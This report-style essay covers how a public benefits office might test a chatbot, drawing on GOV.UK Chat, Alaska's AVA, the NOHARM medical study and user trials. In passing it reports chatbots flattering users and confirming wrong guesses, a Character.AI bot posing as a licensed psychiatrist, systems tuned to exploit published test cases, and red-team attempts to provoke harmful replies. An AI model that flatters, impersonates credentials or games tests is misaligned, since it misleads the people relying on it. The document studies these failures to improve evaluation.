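Illinois's Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. This allows a chatbot like the original Tessa, but it might also have covered the version that gave Maxwell dieting advice, since NEDA promoted it as a prevention resource. Qualifying for the exemption is therefore not evidence that a chatbot is safe.

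Authorities can also act under existing law. Lopopolo describes how Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator posing as a patient had found a chatbot named Emilie that presented itself as a psychiatrist and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid.

The county has no plans to offer therapy, but residents asking about health coverage will mention depression, and residents facing an appeal will ask whether they can win. The chatbot can explain how to find a therapist who accepts their coverage or where to get free legal help. People in immediate danger need a separate procedure. The county should give the chatbot a plain name, such as "benefits information assistant", because "adviser" or "caseworker" would suggest qualifications or authority it lacks.

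### What users need to know at the start

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Users must be told this clearly, no later than their first interaction. The duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk, so it would cover a European version of the county's chatbot. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date. In the United States such duties vary by state. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) lists Utah, California, Colorado and Maine among the states that have enacted or amended them.

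Knowing that it is a machine does not tell people how far to trust it. The Government Digital Service found this out over several rounds of testing. In *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), it lists three beliefs that it met among users:

- answers could be wrong only if the user had asked the question badly
- answers could not be wrong, because they came from GOV.UK
- users would notice any mistake themselves

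Neither a short warning on the start page nor a separate page before the chat worked well enough. The team then put the warnings into the chat as a series of messages, timed so that people could read each one before the next appeared, and asked them to click either "I understand" or "tell me more". After these changes, just under 80% of participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, a much higher share than before. However, the team had also changed how it asked the question, which may explain some of the increase.

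Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes the chatbot's current opening, three screens with one message each. The first explains what the chatbot is for and what it covers. The second reminds people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers, and the third explains how the service uses their conversations. Every answer comes with links to the guidance behind it. In early tests, users followed such links when they wanted reassurance or more detail.

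These tests measured whether people understood the warning, but someone who understands that a chatbot makes mistakes can still act on its answer without checking. Even if 80% of the county's users understood the warning, the other fifth, who would account for 12,000 conversations a month, would be unaware of the risk. In a comment on the 2024 post, Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council objected that most of the effort seemed to be going into explaining why the product wasn't good enough. That is a little unfair, since the team was also improving the chatbot's answers, but a warning doesn't remove the need to reduce errors.

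There is some experimental evidence that expressing doubt in an answer changes how people respond to it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When those answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

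The experiment did not test opening messages, and benefits claimants may not react as paid participants do. It does suggest that the county should attach cautions to specific answers, because a caution on every answer does not help residents tell a risky answer from a safe one. The chatbot could say that an answer is uncertain when it depends on information it lacks, such as whether the retired man's area has a waiver. This will not catch errors that the model presents as certain.

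The county could borrow GOV.UK Chat's three messages and make the second more specific. That message, "Check important answers", leaves people to decide what is important. The county could instead write "Before you miss a deadline or decide not to apply, check the linked page or call us", which names the two decisions most likely to make someone lose their benefits.

### Warmth and flattery

Human-like features such as a name, an avatar or phrases like "I understand" can make a service less intimidating. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 works on language-model chatbots and found arguments that these features encourage people to seek care and widen access to it. It also found concerns that users would credit a chatbot with expertise or real concern for them, rely on it too much and tell it too much. Only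 six of the 22 works reported empirical studies, so much of this debate rests on argument.

Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments, which Ferrario and colleagues summarise, found that human-like cues had only a small positive effect on average, which varied with the task and the type of cue. It counted trust among the positive outcomes. That may be fair for a shop, but the county benefits from more trust only when the chatbot's answer is right.

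Disclosure does not solve this problem, because people apply social habits to machines even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Conversational skill has a similar effect. The Government Digital Service's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* observes that people expect a chatbot to be able to do more when it responds to their wider goals. Users of GOV.UK Chat's app version said it felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot, and the team took this as a reason not to overstate what it could do.

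Sympathy can also be unwelcome. After testing, Alaska's court system removed condolences from its chatbot for bereaved people. In a clinic, sympathy can be a legal matter, because under Illinois's Act "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in response to distress counts as therapeutic communication. Reassurance can also mislead. A resident who writes that she is terrified of losing her food benefits may take "don't worry" to mean that she doesn't need to do anything, when she has ten days left to send a document.

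Flattery is harder to remove from a chatbot than a scripted condolence because nobody writes it into the script. According to the GAO report, chatbots tend to agree with users and reinforce their views, and no single setting turns this off. Companies have to adjust instructions, training rewards and other settings. Relying on ordinary satisfaction scores may make the problem worse. Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, many of whom discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right, rated the replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. A county that let residents choose between two versions could therefore easily end up with the one that agreed with residents more.

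In a benefits office, a chatbot would flatter people mostly by confirming their hopeful guesses. The retired man might write, "I'm 62, so I don't have to work any more, right?" A chatbot that tends to agree could cite the general exemption for people over 60. Testers should ask each important question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong guess attached, and compare the answers.

The chatbot can still be warm. The researchers who corrected Tessa's scripts kept a warm tone while removing the automatic praise, and they saw few problems afterwards. The county's chatbot can use short sentences and ordinary words, thank people for details and repeat an explanation without sounding impatient. It should not claim to understand how someone feels, praise a question or promise that things will work out. If the county is unsure about a friendly phrase, it can test the chatbot with and without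 it and compare how many people open the linked page or call before acting.

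## Testing whether the answers are right

The invented county has decided what its chatbot may answer but doesn't yet know whether the answers are right. To find out, it needs its own test set, a fixed list of questions with agreed standards for a good answer.

### Collecting the questions

The best source of test questions is what residents already ask in emails, calls and searches on the county's website. Staff should remove names but otherwise keep the wording, including spelling mistakes. People who write test questions from memory tend to include every relevant fact and nothing else, which real users seldom do. In *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (Duke Law, 2026), Keith Porcaro, who audits legal chatbots, describes clients' stories as messy, emotional and incomplete. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reported that an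 early version of GOV.UK Chat hallucinated mostly when questions were ambiguous or inappropriate, so a test set of clear, appropriate questions could easily have missed the problem.

A random sample of real questions will contain few of the rare and dangerous ones. Assume, as before, that 300 of the county's 60,000 monthly conversations come from people aged 55 to 64 asking about SNAP's time limit. A random sample of 299 conversations would contain one or two of these on average, and would have a 22% chance of containing none.

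The county therefore also needs a list of the chatbot mistakes that would harm people most. Caseworkers, legal aid lawyers and residents can suggest entries. The list should cover recent rule changes, appeal deadlines, questions that the approved documents can't answer and common misconceptions. Beagle+, a legal information chatbot in British Columbia, at first repeated one such misconception, that private car sales are always final, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*.

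The county should report the two sets of results separately. The random sample gives an estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, and the danger list shows whether it makes particular mistakes. An average of the two would depend mostly on how many dangerous questions the testers happened to write.

### Grading answers by the harm they could do

Experts should write down what a good answer must contain before they see the chatbot's reply, because a fluent reply can make an omission hard to notice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI systems, shows how to do this thoroughly. The researchers took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care and changed enough details to protect the patients. For each case they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug,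 for a total of 4,249 actions.

Three physicians independently rated every action on a scale from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. Ratings of 4 to 6 counted as uncertain and carried no harm grade. The researchers classed an error as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a grade.

One study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Their advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a grader who looked only for false statements would have missed most of them.

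The 24.6% is based on cases that had already puzzled a doctor and on the assumption that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing, so it does not estimate how often patients come to harm. The marking was also strict, and actions that an answer only implied were often counted as missing. The method is more useful to a benefits office than the figure is.

The retired man asked whether he has to work to keep his SNAP benefits. A good answer contains four facts: the general exemption for people over 60, the time limit, the 80-hour monthly requirement and the exemptions from the limit. If the chatbot gives only the first, its factual precision (the share of its statements that are correct) is 100%, but its factual recall (the share of the necessary facts that it includes) is 25%. The county should measure both, then grade each faulty answer by what would happen if the resident acted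 on it. The examples here are invented.

| Grade | Likely result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A little wasted time | Leaves out the link to a form |
| Moderate | A second journey or a short delay | Omits a document needed for an appointment |
| Severe | Lost benefits, lost health coverage or a missed appeal | Tells the retired man that he has no hours to report |

Reviewers should grade a wrong answer by how much it could harm the person who relies on it, not by how wrong it looks. An appeal deadline that is off by one day, for example, could cause someone to miss their chance to appeal.

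Testers also have to repeat questions, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, a tester who asks it once has an 80% chance of missing the fault. Asking five times reduces that chance to 33%, and getting it below 5% takes 14 attempts.

Small changes to the question are worth trying too. The NOHARM researchers made ten versions of each case by adding or changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. The county could mention the retired man's dog or misspell "benefits", neither of which should change the answer. Changing his age from 64 to 65 should change it, because that takes him past the time limit.

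### Using software as a marker

Marking all this by hand is slow, so many teams ask a language model to do it. The evidence on whether that works looks contradictory. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an experiment by Nasser in which different models almost never agreed beyond chance when they scored answers on an absolute scale. Their agreement was 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the automated marker in NOHARM agreed with physicians at 0.80 on a similar measure, slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

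The most likely explanation is that the NOHARM marker had an easier task. Physicians had already decided which actions mattered and how much harm each could do, so the software only had to check whether an answer included them. The county could divide the work the same way. People would set the standards and grades, and software would look for the listed facts.

The county would still need to check the software against people. Staff could mark 200 answers without seeing the software's marks and then compare the results. Overall agreement is a poor test because, if 10 of the 200 answers contain severe errors, software that passes every answer agrees with the staff 95% of the time while catching none of the errors. The county should look at how many of the severe errors the software caught. Ten is too few to be confident about that, so staff should add known bad answers to the batch.

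### Alaska's probate assistant

Probate is the court process for distributing a dead person's property. Alaska's court system wanted a chatbot to help people through it without a lawyer, and hired the legal technology company LawDroid to build the Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts, which provided a grant, told NBC News that it "was supposed to be a three-month project" (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly*, 2026). It took more than fifteen months. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) had described AVA as in its final testing phase in February 2025, eleven months before it opened to the public.

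According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory, AVA was supposed to use only the court's own material, which the developers had turned into vetted pairs of questions and answers. But it still hallucinated when testers asked where to get legal help, suggesting the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although the state has none. Other answers drew false legal conclusions or varied from one attempt to the next.

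The team removed condolences from AVA after testers said they were tired of everyone in their lives saying sorry for their loss. No accuracy test would have detected this problem.

The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. Staff put each one to AVA, recorded the reply and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid used the results to make corrections. The full list took too long because a person had to check every answer. Jeannie Sato, the court system's director of access to justice services, told NBC News that the team cut it to 16 questions. They kept some that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that people would probably ask often. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, puts the shorter list at 15.

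A short list like this is a sensible way to check after each update that old faults have not come back. But it is weak evidence of how often AVA is wrong, because the list is small and the developers had been correcting AVA against the same questions, so success on them may not carry over to others.

The NOHARM researchers published 30% of their test cases and kept the rest private. They then set up two systems to exploit the published cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main study showed this pattern. The county should likewise keep part of its test set from the supplier, and write new questions to replace any that the supplier has used to fix the chatbot.

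Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said that "we need to be 100% accurate". The team had hoped AVA could do what the human facilitators at the court's self-help centre do, but Marz concluded that it was not reliable or complete enough. The team publicly scaled back its goal, which was much better than quietly accepting a lower standard of accuracy.

The Alaska Court System launched its chatbot, AVA, in January 2026 and still offered it on its website in May. Its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* limits the chatbot to information about probate in Alaska and advises users to check each answer against the linked pages. The court keeps transcripts and may let outside organisations audit them and publish a report.

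Such an audit would be much better evidence than 16 questions. Nevada's courts have already had their self-help chatbot audited. *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) rates answers from 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. Duke Law reports that about 46% were "helpful and actionable" and 1% were "harmful", meaning incorrect or misleading in a way that could hurt someone who followed them. A random set of 16 questions would have an 85% chance of missing an error that occurs 1% of the time.

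### How many questions are enough

Suppose a chatbot makes a severe error in a proportion p of its answers. The chance that it answers n randomly chosen questions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a faultless test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 16 questions, p is 17%. If AVA had answered all 16 correctly, and the questions had been a random sample, its true error rate could still have been that high at the usual 95% confidence level. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same result. The last column applies the rates to the 24,000 conversations a month about eligibility or deadlines assumed for the invented county, counting one answer per conversation.

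| Faultless answers | Highest plausible error rate | Errors a month in 24,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 4,100 |
| 91 | 3.2% | 780 |
| 299 | 1% | 240 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 24 |

These figures apply only if there are no failures. If one answer is severely wrong, the county needs 473 questions, with no second failure, to rule out a failure rate above 1%. It can't fix that answer, ask the same 299 questions again and count the result as a clean test.

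Asking the questions costs almost nothing. LawDroid's founder told NBC News that under one set-up 20 queries to AVA cost about 11 cents, so 2,995 would cost about $16. Marking the answers is the main expense. At an assumed five minutes per answer, marking 299 answers takes 25 hours and marking 2,995 takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of one person's full-time work. That is a lot for a small court, but it could be feasible for a service with 60,000 conversations a month. Legal experts reviewed more than 5,300 of Beagle+'s conversations, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory.

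The arithmetic is valid only if the questions are a random draw from what users will ask, in the words they will use. AVA's 16 questions were not. Some were chosen because they were hard, which would make AVA look worse than it is in daily use, and others had already been through rounds of correction, which would make it look better. We can't tell from the score which effect is larger. A sample can also go out of date. Questions collected before Congress raised the SNAP age limit would include few from 60-year-olds worried about the limit.

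Repeated questions don't count as new ones either. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and systems tended to do equally well or badly on all the versions of a case. The researchers put the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 1,100 tasks therefore provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated ones. A county that asks 60 questions five times each learns a good deal about consistency, but it has still tested only 60 different questions.

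### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service has tested its guidance chatbot on a much larger scale. GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation. Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record of the system from October 2025, describes a store of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. An answer takes several steps:

1. A filter blocks inappropriate questions, and a language model sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer.
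2. For an answerable question, the system searches for passages with a similar meaning and moves current, authoritative ones up the list.
3. The model writes an answer from those passages and cites them.
4. Another filter, which also uses a language model, checks the answer before the user sees it.

The team judges the system by six criteria, set out in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

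- groundedness, meaning that answers keep to the retrieved guidance
- relevance and answer rate
- factual accuracy
- factual completeness
- reliability, including consistent answers
- reputational safety, meaning a low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content

Each change had to improve at least one criterion without making the others worse. Automated tests compare the chatbot's answers with ideal ones on measures such as factual precision and recall. Experts also read conversations and mark answers by hand, while specialists try to provoke unwanted responses. Once the chatbot is live, software monitors it and flags possible problems for people to review. The team learned more from reading the outputs closely than from the metrics alone.

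The Government Digital Service reported in March 2026 that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the earlier web pilot, but the Service did not specify which sample the 90% came from. The omission matters less because the margin of error would be under two percentage points with either sample.

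It matters more that nobody outside the team can tell how serious the other 10% were, because the team gave no breakdown by severity. Assessors passed an answer only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and the team explains that a failed answer often dealt with part of the question. Going by the NOHARM results, leaving something out can be the most harmful error, so these partial answers may still have been serious failures.

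An outside test suggests that at least some of the errors were serious. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked the chatbot common tax questions after its launch. The chatbot gave a thorough answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But it said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, when the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Someone who relied on the chatbot's answer could face a large, unexpected bill.

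In another answer, the chatbot told a person with a £33,000 pension that they would not have to repay their winter fuel payment. Whether they must repay it depends on their total taxable income. The chatbot later pointed to the right guidance, but a hurried reader might have stopped at the first sentence. The group found that the chatbot was less than 90% reliable on tax, though the group's test was small and it did not publish a rate. Both results could be right, since a chatbot can have a high average across all of GOV.UK and still do worse on one subject.

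GOV.UK Chat also blocked all 508 recorded attempts to trick it into inappropriate or harmful replies. By the same formula as before, 508 failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.6%. Even that limit is optimistic, because attackers learn from failure and don't choose their methods at random. According to the official record, nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

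### Accuracy and answer rate

If GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy applies to the 88% of in-scope questions that it answers, it answers 792 of every 1,000 in-scope questions accurately and 88 inaccurately, and declines 120. About a fifth of in-scope questions would therefore not get a fully accurate answer, which isn't clear from a headline of "90% accurate".

Developers can usually raise a chatbot's accuracy by making it decline more questions. One that answered only questions about opening hours could score 100%. The table gives three invented settings for the county's chatbot, and the middle one uses GOV.UK Chat's figures.

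| Setting | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 850 | 150 | 0 | 85% |
| Middle | 792 | 88 | 120 | 90% |
| Cautious | 582 | 18 | 400 | 97% |

The best setting depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a wrong answer is less than about twice as bad, the chatbot should answer everything. If it is two to four times as bad, the middle setting does the least harm, and above four times, the cautious setting does. For a question about opening hours, a wrong answer is perhaps twice as bad as a refusal. For an appeal deadline, it might be fifty times as bad, as long as the person who gets the refusal can reach a caseworker in time. The county should therefore choose a setting for each topic.

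When the guidance is incomplete, GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer instead of declining, and points to the most relevant page. This is useful if the answer makes clear what is missing, but testers should count a partial answer as an error if it reads like a complete one.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Two chatbots that each get 100 of 1,000 answers wrong are both 90% accurate. But if one makes 5 severe errors and the other makes 40, with the rest mild, the second could do eight times as much serious damage.

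NOHARM deals with this by weighting mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. On that scale the first chatbot scores 215 points of harm and the second 1,020. Weighting is clearly better than counting errors equally, but the researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of systems stable, not because anyone had found that 24 mild harms equal one severe harm. The county would do better to publish the number of severe errors separately, so that good answers about parking can't offset them.

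### What to compare the chatbot with

Marz argues for perfection because people will act on what AVA tells them, and a wrong answer could be "incredibly damaging" to a family or an estate. That is a good reason to keep looking for errors, but perfection doesn't work as a pass mark because no test can establish it. Even after 2,995 faultless answers, AVA could have an error rate of one in a thousand.

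Insisting on perfection can also cause harm. In the NOHARM study, recommending no action had more potential for harm than the advice of any model tested. This is partly because the study used cases in which specialists had something to recommend. But people who ask a benefits office for help usually need to do something too.

The accuracy of the human service is a more realistic standard, and it may be lower than officials expect. In NOHARM's trial with 101 generalist physicians, those who could consult an AI model did better than those who couldn't, but still scored below the leading models working alone. Gosciak and colleagues tested Los Angeles caseworkers on difficult SNAP questions, and the caseworkers got about half of them right without help.

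Written tests leave out much of what makes a caseworker useful, such as asking the caller follow-up questions or checking their file. The county could make a fairer comparison, and also learn about its call centre, by having testers put the same questions to its own telephone line and having markers grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

Porcaro favours comparing a chatbot with everything else people could use, telling Duke Law that "the answer is not AI or nothing." For many residents, the next best option is now a general-purpose chatbot. The Open Data Institute found that such models are generally accurate on questions about UK public services. It also found that, unless someone configures them to, they don't reliably prioritise official information or admit when they don't know.

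Suppose that without the county's chatbot, 50 of every 100 residents would reach a caseworker, who gives the right answer 90% of the time. Another 20 would read the website (right 70% of the time), 20 would ask a general-purpose chatbot (75%), and 10 would give up and get no answer. In total, 74 would get the right answer. If all 100 instead used a county chatbot that performed like GOV.UK Chat, 79 would get it, a modest improvement. But all the benefit would go to the people who wouldn't have reached a caseworker. For the 50 who would have, the chance of a right answer would fall from 90% to 79%. The obvious remedy is to keep the telephone number where everyone can see it, so that people who would rather call still do.

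Reviewers should watch for a flaw in this comparison. If the next best option is a telephone line that the county has neglected, almost any chatbot will be better, so the county's neglect becomes an argument for launching a bad one.

The county should compare the chatbot with the next best option to judge whether it does more good than harm overall, and set a ceiling on severe errors that applies however bad the alternatives are. For example, it could require a random sample large enough to rule out a severe error rate above 1%, and no severe errors on the danger list. At 1%, up to 240 residents a month could still receive a severely wrong answer about eligibility or deadlines, so the reviewers may well want a lower ceiling and a longer test. They should write down the ceiling before the first results arrive, because after a year's work it is tempting to accept whatever the chatbot scored.

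## Testing with the people who will depend on it

The invented county's chatbot could stay under its ceiling for severe errors and still leave residents no better off. In a test marked by experts, someone has already put each problem into words, and the marker knows which part of the answer matters. A resident has to describe the problem and pick out the important part of the answer alone, then act on it. The retired man might type "will my food stamps stop?" without giving his age, get an accurate answer about renewal dates and do nothing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difficulty of putting a problem into words the "preformulation gap" and argues that tests on ready-made cases miss it.

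### Ten medical scenarios

The most thorough measurement of this problem comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten invented medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four others had listed the relevant conditions, and naming any one of them counted as correct.

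The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

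| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who had a model's help named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about equally well on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

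On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when alone but mentioned one in only 69% of conversations. The researchers attribute this drop of 26 percentage points to information that never passed between user and model. At least another 34 points were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answers after the model had mentioned it. The models typically suggested two or three conditions, and 34% of their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

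The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model might say. The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

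Exam scores didn't predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

Having a second language model play the patient is a cheaper way to test conversations. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, with ten simulated patients trying each of 30 combinations of model and scenario. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the rates for real participants. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores. The county could use simulated residents to look for crashes and endless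 loops, but their success would be weak evidence of what real residents will do.

Nobody in the study was ill. Participants worked from a written description they could reread, which is easier than noticing and describing your own symptoms, so real patients might do worse. But people with a real headache have a stronger reason to persevere than people paid £2.25 to complete a survey.

### Newer models and better interviews

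Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old, which is a fair objection to part of the result. Even on their own, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so much of the failure on that measure came from the models, and better ones should reduce it. The objection is weaker for the conditions, which the models could already identify.

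Newer models don't always give better advice on where to seek care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT ten times each on 45 cases. The best reached 78% accuracy, and newer versions did no better overall. The versions tested, such as o4-mini, are now out of date, and no members of the public took part.

A chatbot can make up for an incomplete first message by asking questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a Google chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Those four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. A list counted as accurate if the person's diagnosis was among the top five. Doctors who read the same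 conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot. These results don't depend on having the latest model, since the user-led version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older one.

Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the study assessed the chatbot's list, not what people did after reading it. It therefore shows how to recover some of the first 26 points that Bean and colleagues' participants lost, but not how to recover the other 34.

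Patients benefited from a chatbot called PreA in a trial at two hospitals in western China. The trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), included 2,069 patients and carers who were about to see a specialist. Two-thirds of them first spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, which asked about the problem and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients who used it without staff help rated the ease of communicating with their doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who did not use it. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. Consultations were shorter at every level of education and income, and 15% of the participants had no more than primary schooling.

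The patients knew whether they had used PreA, which may have affected their ratings, and shorter consultations aren't always better. The specialists also rated PreA's reports far above the usual ones, but those gave only the patient's age and sex. Still, the trial is encouraging because PreA ran on a small OpenAI model of the same generation as GPT-4o. Patients, carers and hospital staff had helped design it for one task, and everyone who used it went on to see a doctor, who could correct its mistakes. The nearest equivalent for the county would be a chatbot that prepares a resident for a call with a caseworker.

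Teaching people to use a chatbot can help as well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces the same health chatbot, and gave half of them short video lessons on skills such as starting and ending a conversation. In their conversations, the people who received the lessons showed a better understanding of their own health needs, with an average score of 2.95 compared with 2.34 for the others. The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 or over as for younger people. Since everyone had the chatbot, the trial did not test whether having it was better than having none.

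In a study offered to 5,960 US adults, Google tested an assistant that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that people who used the assistant were more likely to say they felt prepared than people who used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both groups were surveyed right after the conversation, so the results don't show how the appointments went.

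None of these trials measured whether people at home, using a current model, went on to choose the right care, so the county has to run its own test. Its residents may do better than Bean and colleagues' participants did, but the county can't assume that a newer model has solved the problem.

### Changing one detail at a time

A chatbot can also do well on average while working badly for some people. Bean and colleagues recruited only people who spoke English, so their results don't cover people who don't. Before recruiting anyone, the county can check whether the chatbot's answers change depending on who seems to be asking.

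In paired testing, a tester writes two versions of a question that differ in one feature, such as the spelling, the dialect, or the sex or race the person mentions, and compares the answers. If the feature doesn't affect how the rules apply, the content of the answers should be the same. Sending Harbor Group's leasing chatbot two questions about a flat, one that mentioned a housing voucher and one that didn't, would have made the alleged ban obvious.

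TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes a test of this kind on OpenAI's health chatbot. Stating a race or gender did not typically change its advice. But when users played down their symptoms, or mentioned friends or family who did, the chatbot was more likely to suggest less urgent care. Many people who contact a benefits office begin with "it's probably nothing, but I got this letter", so the county should test that opening alongside a plain statement that the letter has arrived.

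Staff can treat people differently too. Gosciak and colleagues varied the age or sex of the imaginary clients in their SNAP test. When these details made no difference to the right answer, changing them had no significant effect on caseworkers' accuracy, with or without a chatbot's suggestions. Caseworkers did worse on questions where they did matter, though those questions may simply have been harder.

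*MIRA* (2026) varied 60 low-risk health questions by language (English or Chinese), formality and signs of how much the person knew about health. It also tested an extra instruction meant to stop models from watering down their answers, which helped some models but made DeepSeek's answers worse on one measure. A supplier that promises to fix a gap with a better instruction should therefore have to show that the instruction works on the county's own model.

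In an invented example, the county writes 200 questions in both standard English and a local dialect. The chatbot answers both versions correctly for 170 questions and neither correctly for 8. It answers only the standard version correctly for 18 questions and only the dialect version correctly for 4. Its accuracy is 94% for standard English and 87% for the dialect. To check whether this gap could be due to chance, the county looks only at the 22 questions where the results differ. If dialect made no difference, these would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur by chance about once in 230 tests.

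A single mismatched pair proves very little, because the chatbot may give different answers even to identical questions. The county's accuracy test repeats some questions, which will show how often that happens.

Testing a chatbot in other languages takes more than a translated test set. In *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, Guarino describes a small live test in which a user switched to Haitian Creole and the model carried on in Creole. This is an advantage over a scripted chatbot, but it also means that a resident could get fluent advice in a language that nobody in the office can read. The county needs native speakers who know the benefits rules to mark those answers. If it can't find any for a language, it should offer a telephone interpreter instead of the chatbot.

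### Keyboards, voices and old phones

Some people can't use even a perfect answer because of how it appears on the screen. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reported that GOV.UK Chat was available at launch only in an app that needed iOS 16 or Android 10 or later. People with no phone, or one too old to run those versions, could not use it.

The app also had known faults that affected people who rely on assistive technology. According to the Government Digital Service's *Accessibility statement for the GOV.UK app* (2026), Android users who navigate with an external keyboard could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers. Those links were their main protection against a wrong answer. When an answer was very long, the screen did not scroll to the part a screen reader was reading, so a partially sighted user would hear one passage while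 looking at another.

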